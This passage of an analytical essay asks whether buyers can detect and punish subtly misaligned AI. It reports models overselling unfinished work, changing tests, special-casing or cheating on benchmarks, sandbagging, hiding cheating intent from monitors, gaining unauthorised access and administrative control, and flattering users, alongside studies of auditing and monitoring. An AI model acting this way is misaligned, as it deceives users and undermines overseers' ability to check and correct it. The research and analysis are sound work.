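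Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests were small and badly controlled, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, seems to have been involved in them. In a better-controlled government test in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved more slowly than typists given extra practice on QWERTY. Later laboratory studies found that Dvorak's advantage was a few per cent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why, if retraining paid for itself in ten days, no large employer had retrained its typists and kept the savings.

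Dvorak's supporters accuse the director of the 1956 test of bias, and David maintained that small early events can still decide which standard wins. But Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on the keyboard. If Dvorak typists are only a few per cent faster, *g* may well be smaller than *s*, and then the market made no mistake.

Their employer argument also suggests a limit on how bad a locked-in product can be. If a product is far worse than an alternative, somebody can make money by paying people to switch or by building a converter, but nobody has much reason to do this if it is only slightly worse. Lock-in is therefore more likely to preserve small defects than large ones, and subtle misalignment would often look like a small defect to each user.

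### Social media as a collective trap

The QWERTY dispute is about whether a better product lost, but social media may leave users worse off than if nobody had it, even if no better product exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

The researchers repeatedly asked students to choose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks for a stated sum, until they had narrowed each student's price to a $20 range. A computer separately generated a payment, and one randomly chosen student at each university could receive it for deactivating if they had already accepted a lower sum. Students could not raise the payment by asking for more, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The researchers then repeated the exercise, this time supposing that they would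 also pay other students at the university to leave. Finally, they asked students to choose whether everyone taking part, including themselves, should leave together.

The table gives average values for people who used the apps, taken from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Some press coverage, such as UNSW (2026), gives the earlier version's figures for TikTok, $59 and $28.

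| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves and others are offered money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The drop from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since TikTok is less useful with fewer friends on it. The change from wanting money to offering it is more surprising. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user values being on TikTok with everyone else at −$24, and being the only one to leave at −$79, which is $55 worse. Students stay on the app because leaving alone would be worse, even though they would pay for a campus without TikTok, which no student can bring about alone.

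In this experiment, the $55 measures how much worse it is to be left out, although economists normally treat such a figure as a measure of how much the product benefits its user. High demand therefore shows that people prefer having a product to being without it while others have it, but cannot show that they are glad it exists. The same caution would apply to an AI tool that people used mainly because they feared falling behind colleagues who used it.

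Several results support this interpretation. Among students who wished the app they used did not exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as a reason for still using it. People without an account would pay even more than users to have everyone leave. When the researchers ran the experiment with map apps, which involve little social pressure, students wanted to keep them, and only 5 per cent would have preferred a world without them.

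The result is much weaker for Instagram, which only 46 per cent of users valued negatively, compared with 60 per cent for TikTok. The typical Instagram user is therefore probably not in a trap by this measure. Although 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid for the four-week break, only 33 per cent said they would rather live without TikTok altogether, so some may have wanted only a temporary break.

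The sample was also limited. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. The 2023 version excluded inattentive students and those who rejected their own answers, which left 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users. The joint departure would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and those asked about Instagram put the chance of that at 45 per cent on average. Students who thought it more likely were also keener on the joint departure, so scepticism may have led the study to underestimate the trap.

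Students may have wanted everyone to leave so that they could all meet on a better app. The researchers reply that most users already have several apps, and that the few who had only one were at least as negative. But a later experiment in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. Closing one app might therefore push its users together into another, where the same fear of missing out could keep them.

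### Self-control and time spent

Even without pressure from friends, many people use social media more than they want to. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured how long they spent on their phones.

For three weeks the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. Other participants received a tool that let them set a daily limit for each app, starting the following day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the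 tool for three weeks, though people with perfect self-control would not need it.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they could not fully allow for them when deciding what to use.

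The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. Participants volunteered after seeing Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a tool left in a phone's settings menu would probably do less. Reducing use improved people's reported well-being only slightly.

Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, compared with benefits of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion for individual platforms, and they do not conclude that social media harm users overall. But those benefits come from studies that take other people's use as given, the method Bursztyn and colleagues criticise. If much of what a user would demand for leaving is compensation for being left out, the true benefits are smaller and could be negative. Neither study settles whether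 social media harm the population as a whole, because the first measured habits among adults and the second measured social pressure among students.

### The historical cases compared

The table compares the cases with the five premises of the market argument. Researchers have studied most of these products because they lasted, so the table cannot show how often a product survives when a premise fails. The years run to 2026 for products still in use.

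| Case | Premises that failed | Years it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Buyers could not detect the harm | 4 on sale in West Germany, but only days after Lenz's warning |
| Leaded petrol | Harm fell mostly on others; the industry controlled most of the research | 71 in the US and 96 worldwide, from the 1925 conference |
| Asbestos | Buyers and workers could not detect the harm for decades; much of it fell on workers | 94 in the US, from the 1930 report; still on sale elsewhere |
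| Cigarettes | Sellers distorted the evidence; addiction made leaving hard; many buyers enjoyed the product | 76 so far, from the studies of 1950 |
| QWERTY keyboard | Leaving was costly, though a better alternative may not have existed | 90 so far, from Dvorak's patent |
| Instagram | Leaving alone was costly; many users enjoyed it | 16 so far, from its launch, with the harm still in dispute |

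## Can buyers tell that an AI system is subtly misaligned?

People who took thalidomide or handled asbestos had no practical way to examine these products for hidden dangers. Users of an AI system are better placed because they can see and check its work. Whether they do depends mainly on how much effort or money a check takes and how soon it produces a result.

### Which AI work can a buyer check?

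The table sorts some common uses of AI by how easily a buyer can check the result.

| Work | What a check involves | When a flaw is likely to show | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short script | Running it | Within minutes | Experience good |
| Large program | Running tests, then having an expert read the code | Often months later, when somebody changes it or uses it in an unusual way | Partly experience, partly credence |
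| Legal memo | Looking up the cases it cites, then repeating the research to find any it missed | When an opponent or a court finds the gap, if either does | Mostly credence |
| Research result | Repeating the analysis or experiment | When somebody tries to build on it | Mostly credence |
| Strategic advice | Estimating what would have happened otherwise | Years later, if ever | Credence good |

Anyone can find out within minutes that a case cited in a legal memo doesn't exist. It is harder to notice that a memo has left out an awkward case, because it looks exactly like a memo written when there was no such case to find.

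Buyers may also have good reason not to check. Suppose that a piece of work has a serious flaw with probability *f*, that the flaw would cost the buyer *L*, and that a check costing *k* finds it with probability *q*. The check is worth making only if

*fqL* > *k*.

If 5 per cent of memos have a flaw that would cost the client $10,000, and a second lawyer would find 80 per cent of those flaws, a check is worth $400 on average. If the lawyer charges $2,000, a sensible client accepts the memo unchecked. A client can check a script by running it, which costs almost nothing, so the check is worthwhile even if little is at stake.

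A large buyer could check a sample of the work instead of all of it. But if a law firm checks 50 memos from a supplier with a 5 per cent flaw rate, it will find 2.5 flawed ones on average, compared with 1.5 for a supplier with a 3 per cent rate. That difference is too small to show which supplier is better.

### Greenblatt's account of overselling

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described an expert's experience of using current models for the cases in the lower rows of that table. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he wrote that they often oversell their work, play down its problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he found these problems worst on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check.

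In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a body of code handled simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described the leftover code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility.

Another model ran a script to set up new computers. The script produced errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. Another time, he had several AI agents work separately on improving a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches. One agent had blatantly cheated, but the merging model did not point this out, so Greenblatt wasted time refining a mixture that included the cheat.

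He eventually noticed the problem in each of these cases, which is some reason for optimism. The failed computers and the unconverted code were experience goods for him, because he went on to use them. He is less hopeful about work that nobody can test by using it. His impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. If he is right, buyers who judge by appearance will become more satisfied while the gap between appearance and quality widens.

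Greenblatt doubts that the models have coherent hidden goals. He suspects they have habits that training rewarded because graders of hard-to-check tasks could not tell complete work from work that only seemed complete. A model that silently skipped the part most likely to fail would have scored well.

Asking the model directly is a surprisingly easy way to detect some of these problems. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. The merging model likewise acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked. A buyer who knows the right question is therefore considerably more likely to detect a problem, but it is hard to know what to ask. A general request to look over the work often produced no warning about a massive flaw, even though the model could identify the flaw when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

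He also had separate AI reviewers inspect the work. They usually assessed simple cases reasonably well, but the written summaries sometimes persuaded them that a failed project had succeeded. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that made honest progress. In the worst cases, prompts and reviews that he had tailored to the problem solved about 80 per cent of one aspect of it and about 50 per cent of another, but few ordinary customers would put in that much work.

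### Do other researchers agree?

Some well-placed researchers have a better opinion of current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", although he remained very worried about future ones. He was writing about earlier models, five months before Greenblatt. Rohan Subramani, in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that, on the vast majority of inputs, AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what users and developers intend.

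These views conflict with Greenblatt's less than they appear to. Most requests to a chatbot are short and ordinary, so a model could handle nearly all of them well and still oversell its work on most long research projects. Subramani himself thinks that bad behaviour on a tiny minority of inputs could cause a catastrophe. Where failures occur also matters more to the market argument than how often they occur, because a low overall failure rate is only mildly reassuring if the failures are concentrated in work that buyers cannot check.

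Greenblatt's evidence has more serious limits. It is one expert's experience, and he says he uses the models in unusual ways, often running many agents for long periods without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software. He also can't always tell a misaligned model from one that made a mistake, and people have told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less. Experts and ordinary users could test his impression about appearance and quality by grading successive models' work to see whose grades rise faster, but he offers no such measurement.

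Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them partly to motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion because it is convenient. Greenblatt had already described the same habit in models that invented time limits to excuse unfinished work.

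He expected the market to help with some of this. He put the chance at about 70 per cent that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally close to the limit of what models can do, and at about 45 per cent that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it. The theory of credence goods would predict this pattern.

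### How often do models cheat on tests?

In September 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, collected recent measurements of reward hacking in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The paper reports several high rates, though they measure different things. The table also includes the result of an Anthropic test that Greenblatt cites.

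| Who measured, and on what | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, on an early version of the coding test MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool, on the software test SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions |
| Anthropic, on impossible tasks with clear instructions not to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview | Cheated in about 20% |
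| Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, on transcripts of real coding sessions | Various coding agents | Severe cases of overselling or evading oversight in nearly 2% |

Telling a model not to cheat often makes little difference. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts whether or not METR added "Please do not cheat" to the original instructions. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated in 95 per cent.

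Frequent cheating on tests is a problem for buyers even if the same model behaves better at work. Many companies choose a model from its published scores before they have used it much. If a model found most of its answers instead of working them out, its score overstates how well it will do on problems with no published answer. METR declined to treat its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measure of ability, because Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model.

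The Transluce figure comes closest to what customers meet in practice. At a rate of 2 per cent, a programmer who runs five sessions a day would meet a severe case about every ten working days. A careful user could learn about the problem at that rate, if they recognised the cases. But the transcripts are of coding sessions, and code is among the easiest AI work to check. Transluce could also count only the cases that its own method detected.

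It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench produced a similar result, except for Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. Rogero is more confident that cheating is becoming more sophisticated. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

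In an older medical example, researchers trained a model to identify pneumonia in chest scans, and it learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The model worked well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and much worse on scans from elsewhere. A hospital that bought such a system could discover the flaw by comparing the system's answers with later diagnoses, but a doctor couldn't discover it by looking at one plausible answer.

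### Karnofsky's objection to falling complaint rates

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to improve AI by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes) that these fixes could hide problems as well as remove them.

His story begins with companies that sell AI for customer service. Their systems sometimes give false information about products, explain how to do something illegal, or refuse to answer reasonable questions. The companies recreate the situations where this happens, penalise the bad answers and reward better ones. Complaints fall, and observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, because nobody can sell an unsafe system.

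Later, more capable systems do scientific research, and some fake data to make their discoveries look better. The companies respond in the same way, and again the incidents become rarer. A manager shows a colleague a chart of the decline and predicts that a large enough model will have no incidents. The colleague replies that the chart would look the same if the systems were learning to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his drug use so well.

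A complaint rate can reveal little about how many harmful errors a model makes. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful errors in every 10,000 conversations, 60 obvious and 40 hidden. Users complain about 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 5 per cent of the hidden ones. The developer then trains the model until only 6 obvious errors remain. The other 54 obvious errors may all be gone, or half of them may have become hidden.

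| Per 10,000 conversations | Before training | After, if the 54 errors disappear | After, if 27 of them become hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden errors | 40 | 40 | 67 |
| All errors | 100 | 46 | 73 |
| Complaints | 56 | 7.4 | 8.75 |

Complaints fall by 87 per cent in one case and 84 per cent in the other, so the developer could hardly tell the two cases apart by counting complaints. But the model still makes 46 per cent of its original errors in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. Even without concealment, complaints fall by more than errors do, because developers fix the errors that people complain about.

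Experiments support this mechanism. OpenAI researchers used an AI monitor to read the notes a model writes while working on a problem, which often mention an intention to cheat. When they also used the monitor to penalise notes that mentioned cheating during training, the model could learn to omit the intention and keep cheating. In an Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to reward hack also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a customer who tried the model only in a chat window would have thought the training had worked.

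Karnofsky's wider story is a scenario, and he says its details are unlikely to match events. Greenblatt's experience also fits it poorly in one respect, because the models readily admit to unfinished work when asked, whereas Armstrong denied doping for years. The falling incident rates of today's models may largely reflect real improvement. The objection is that a buyer who sees only the rates can't tell whether they do.

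Karnofsky also borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, based only on a trial or an interview. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child and some want the money, but all of them behave well at the interview. Hanson doubted that stupid advisers would serve his twelve-year-old monarch better, but a more intelligent applicant will find it easier to pass the interview whatever their motives. Buyers of AI have an advantage over the child because they can consult other customers and specialists who have tested the same system.

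### What can experts and developers find?

Once inspectors' scores were displayed, Los Angeles diners could avoid dirty restaurants without seeing the kitchens. AI buyers might rely on specialists in the same way, if specialists can find what ordinary users miss. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery, deference to users and secret political loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess when questioned. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation produced ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

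When the agent could only chat with the models, as an ordinary customer would, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best methods that relied on its responses. The gains shrank or vanished for the models the researchers had trained most thoroughly to keep quiet.

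Some behaviours were much easier to detect than others. The agent reliably found flattery through conversation alone, because the models flattered in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find. The agent identified it in only 17 of 64 investigations by chatting, but in 41 when it had summaries of conversations from a separate automated tester. A user may therefore notice that a chatbot flatters them but miss that it gives way whenever they push back, although giving way is more likely to distort its advice.

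These rates probably overstate how often a customer would find a problem, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that each model had a hidden behavior. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and each investigation was short. A stronger agent with more time would presumably do better.

Human experts did worse in a different auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. The auditors, from a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, spent up to 160 working hours examining five models without knowing which ones were sandbagging. They correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

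The auditors then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models themselves. This time they caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, about as many as random guessing would get. Taylor and colleagues were better at removing the fault than recognising it, since training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. A developer might therefore fix some hidden flaws without learning which models had them.

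The game involved only five models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable detection rate. Its designers also built the models to fool the auditors, and flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining models' behaviour, points out that nobody knows how well results from such games carry over to accidental flaws. False accusations also matter commercially, because buyers will stop listening to auditors who condemn sound products as often as bad ones.

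### Inspecting a model's internals

Developers can also look inside a model, which customers who use it over the internet cannot do. A language model represents its current state as activations, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information.

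When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for Karnofsky's worry because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. In a separate automated exercise, AI auditors with the method were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than auditors without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released versions for popular open models, which anyone can download, so a customer with skilled engineers could use the method too.

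Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), said that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining them, which had proved difficult. The team had more success translating models' internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on this method in its products. However, the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

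Lindsey also suggests that developers may come to need them more, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one benchmark in MIRI's review, models that cheated openly justified it in 72 per cent of cases. If later models write less down, developers will lose some of this evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

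Even a developer with full access can overlook serious misbehaviour for some time. According to Rogero, OpenAI models exploited one of the company's internal systems for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to take administrative control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company now applies to its internal use of AI. It has four automated layers, starting with probes of a model's activations, followed by a human response. A customer with a chatbot subscription could not afford to build anything similar.

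Developers are therefore much better able than buyers to find subtle misalignment, though they are far from certain to find it. That helps buyers only if developers look for it and then fix or disclose what they find. Under the reputation condition, developers' incentive to fix or disclose a problem depends on how likely buyers are to find out otherwise.

### How long could a hidden flaw last?

A customer who uses an AI system once every working day uses it about 250 times a year. If the chance of noticing a flaw is one in ten each time, the customer will notice it after ten uses on average, or two weeks. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average wait is 10,000 uses, or 40 years.

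The developer's incentive to avoid the flaw falls just as sharply when customers are less likely to notice it. The firm in the earlier example earns 10 per period, taken here to be three months. If the customer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the flaw at each use, discovery within a period is almost certain, and the firm would give up a saving of nearly 90 per period to avoid discovery. If the chance is one in 10,000, the firm would give up less than 0.6, or about 6 per cent of its profit.

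However, both calculations assume a single customer. If a million people each use a system once a day, they will notice a one-in-10,000 flaw about 100 times a day. Most who notice it will dismiss it as an ordinary mistake, so suppose that one in a hundred reports it and that someone sees a pattern after 50 reports. The table gives the average time until discovery.

| Chance of noticing per use | One customer alone | 1,000 customers pooling reports | 1 million customers pooling reports |
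|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | Less than an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 years | 200 years | 10 weeks |

With a million customers, pooling reports cuts the wait from 40 years to 10 weeks. This is a strong argument for the market, at least for the most popular chatbots. With 1,000 customers, pooling doesn't help, because many would notice the flaw on their own before 50 reports accumulated. Specialised systems, such as those for insurance claims or mining surveys, may have no more than 1,000 customers.

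The average chance of noticing also hides differences between users. If one user in a thousand is an expert who notices the flaw one time in ten, and nobody else notices it, the average is still one in 10,000. A million customers would then include about 1,000 experts, and everyone could benefit from their reports. But if no user can recognise the flaw, as with bad strategic advice when nobody has tried the alternative, having more users doesn't help anyone notice it.

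Reports also have to be similar enough for someone to connect them. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often, and OpenAI traced the habit to training that rewarded a "nerdy" personality. Those mentions were easy to recognise and count. But if a model slightly favours whatever its user already believes, one person may receive overconfident investment advice while another receives too little criticism of a business plan, and neither has reason to think the same flaw affected them both.

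A developer could still find such a flaw by counting complaints of every kind. If ordinary mistakes produce 1,000 complaints per million uses and the flaw adds 100, the increase is about three times the normal random variation, so the developer has a good chance of noticing it. A company that uses the system 10,000 times would expect ten complaints from ordinary mistakes and one from the flaw, and it could not distinguish that one extra complaint from chance. The seller therefore holds most of the data that could expose the flaw.

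To detect a flaw from complaints, even the seller needs to know how many a sound model would produce. The seller would naturally compare the model with its previous one, but if that model had the same flaw, the number of complaints will not rise. Early research on leaded petrol had a similar problem because it lacked a comparison group that had not been exposed to lead.

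## Do buyers of AI punish misaligned behaviour or reward it?

Buyers who notice a flaw will leave over it only if they dislike it. Programmers generally dislike code that merely passes its tests, because they have to repair it later, but many people enjoy flattery.

### Complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes special-cased tests when writing software, writing code for the particular examples in a test instead of solving the general problem. For example, if the tests for a program that calculates delivery charges check three parcels, a model can pass by writing the correct charges for those three into the code, but the program will fail on other parcels.

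Anthropic described the behaviour in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests. Reward hacking during training caused it, and it usually appeared after the model had failed several times to find a general solution. Sometimes the model changed the tests to match its faulty code. People who tried the model before release missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use, but automated checks of the training records found it. Anthropic reduced the problem without eliminating it, released the model, and advised customers to watch for signs such as unexpected changes to test files.

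Programmers complained about the special-casing and about the model's broader tendency to do more than they had asked. In *Claude 3.7 vs. 3.5 in Cursor*, a discussion on the Cursor coding tool's forum, one user said Claude 3.7 could spend five minutes adding unwanted code, and had gone back to Claude 3.5. Another found its habits annoying but thought it generally wrote better code. A user in a second discussion, *Claude3.7-Thinking is Coding Cursor*, had also switched to 3.5. Claude 3.5 is also an Anthropic model, so the two users who switched were still using the company's products.

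Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and announced that they were 65 per cent less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. An employee told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company had cut reward hacking by about 80 per cent, and called the older model "a little bit over-eager". Companies rarely advertise fixes that customers don't care about, so the announcement is some evidence that the complaints mattered. But Anthropic had found the flaw before its customers did, and might have fixed it without the complaints.

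Cheating became rarer but did not disappear. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems when it had no instructions against cheating, a lower rate than any earlier Claude model's. Impossible problems have no honest solution, so cheating should be much less common in ordinary work.

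No public figures show how much the cheating affected sales. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, so it must have gained far more customers than it lost. It might have grown faster without the cheating, but buyers evidently put up with some of it from a model that was otherwise good at programming, much as Hanson's agency argument would predict.

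Business customers reacted more angrily in spring 2026, though to a decline in quality rather than to misalignment. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in its programming tool, Claude Code, set to reason at length before answering. Users complained that it was slow and sometimes seemed to freeze. In early March the company lowered the default effort from high to medium, according to Fortune (2026). Customers then complained about the quality of its work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

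Anthropic denied that it had deliberately weakened the model, but said it would test high effort as the default for customers on its team and enterprise plans. On 23 April it also reset usage limits for all subscribers. Professional users noticed the decline and got a response within a few weeks. But the change that caused the decline had followed other complaints from users. Buyers notice a slow answer immediately and a worse one only later, so their complaints can lead a developer to lower quality before they lead it to restore it.

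### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Its engineers had prepared many versions and compared the best few in A/B tests on small groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it because users had responded so well.

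Even a small rise in return visits is valuable to a company. If a customer comes back each week with probability *r*, and otherwise leaves for good, they keep using the product for an average of

1/(1 − *r*) weeks.

Raising *r* from 0.95 to 0.96 extends this from 20 weeks to 25, so a version that people like slightly more can get 25% more use.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, a model produces answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

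The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, though some said the model felt slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

Many users hated the update. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

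The public could reject a version that test users had preferred because an A/B test averages the reactions of ordinary users, most of whom see only their own conversations. The complaints came from a vocal group who posted theirs online. A user may enjoy one compliment, but absurd compliments to different people are obviously a defect when seen together. Users who liked the update also had little reason to write about it.

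Public anger led OpenAI to remove only the most obvious flattery from ChatGPT. The company restored a version from late March, known as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, counted GG among the updates that had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and programming than the version before it. Customers choose a whole product, so a flaw can survive if it comes with enough improvements. GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

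In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more likely to challenge delusions. Some users found it cold, said they felt they had lost a friend, and demanded the old model back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Competition was pushing the company towards a friendlier chatbot, and possibly a more flattering one.

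OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Only subscribers could choose it, so this figure understates the demand. But OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only 0.15 per cent of users, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Frequent use is also an unreliable sign that a product is good for people. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more. Either way, a company that measures satisfaction only by return visits would count its heaviest users as its most satisfied customers.

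### How flattery affects the people who receive it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied flattery in ordinary advice. They first gave 11 models 11,587 questions and statements and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The models reportedly endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of cases, so a difference of 48 points would put the models at about 87 per cent. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

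Another 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the rate at which humans sided with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts. Random guessing would also have excused about half the posters, so this result could reflect poor moral judgement as well as flattery.

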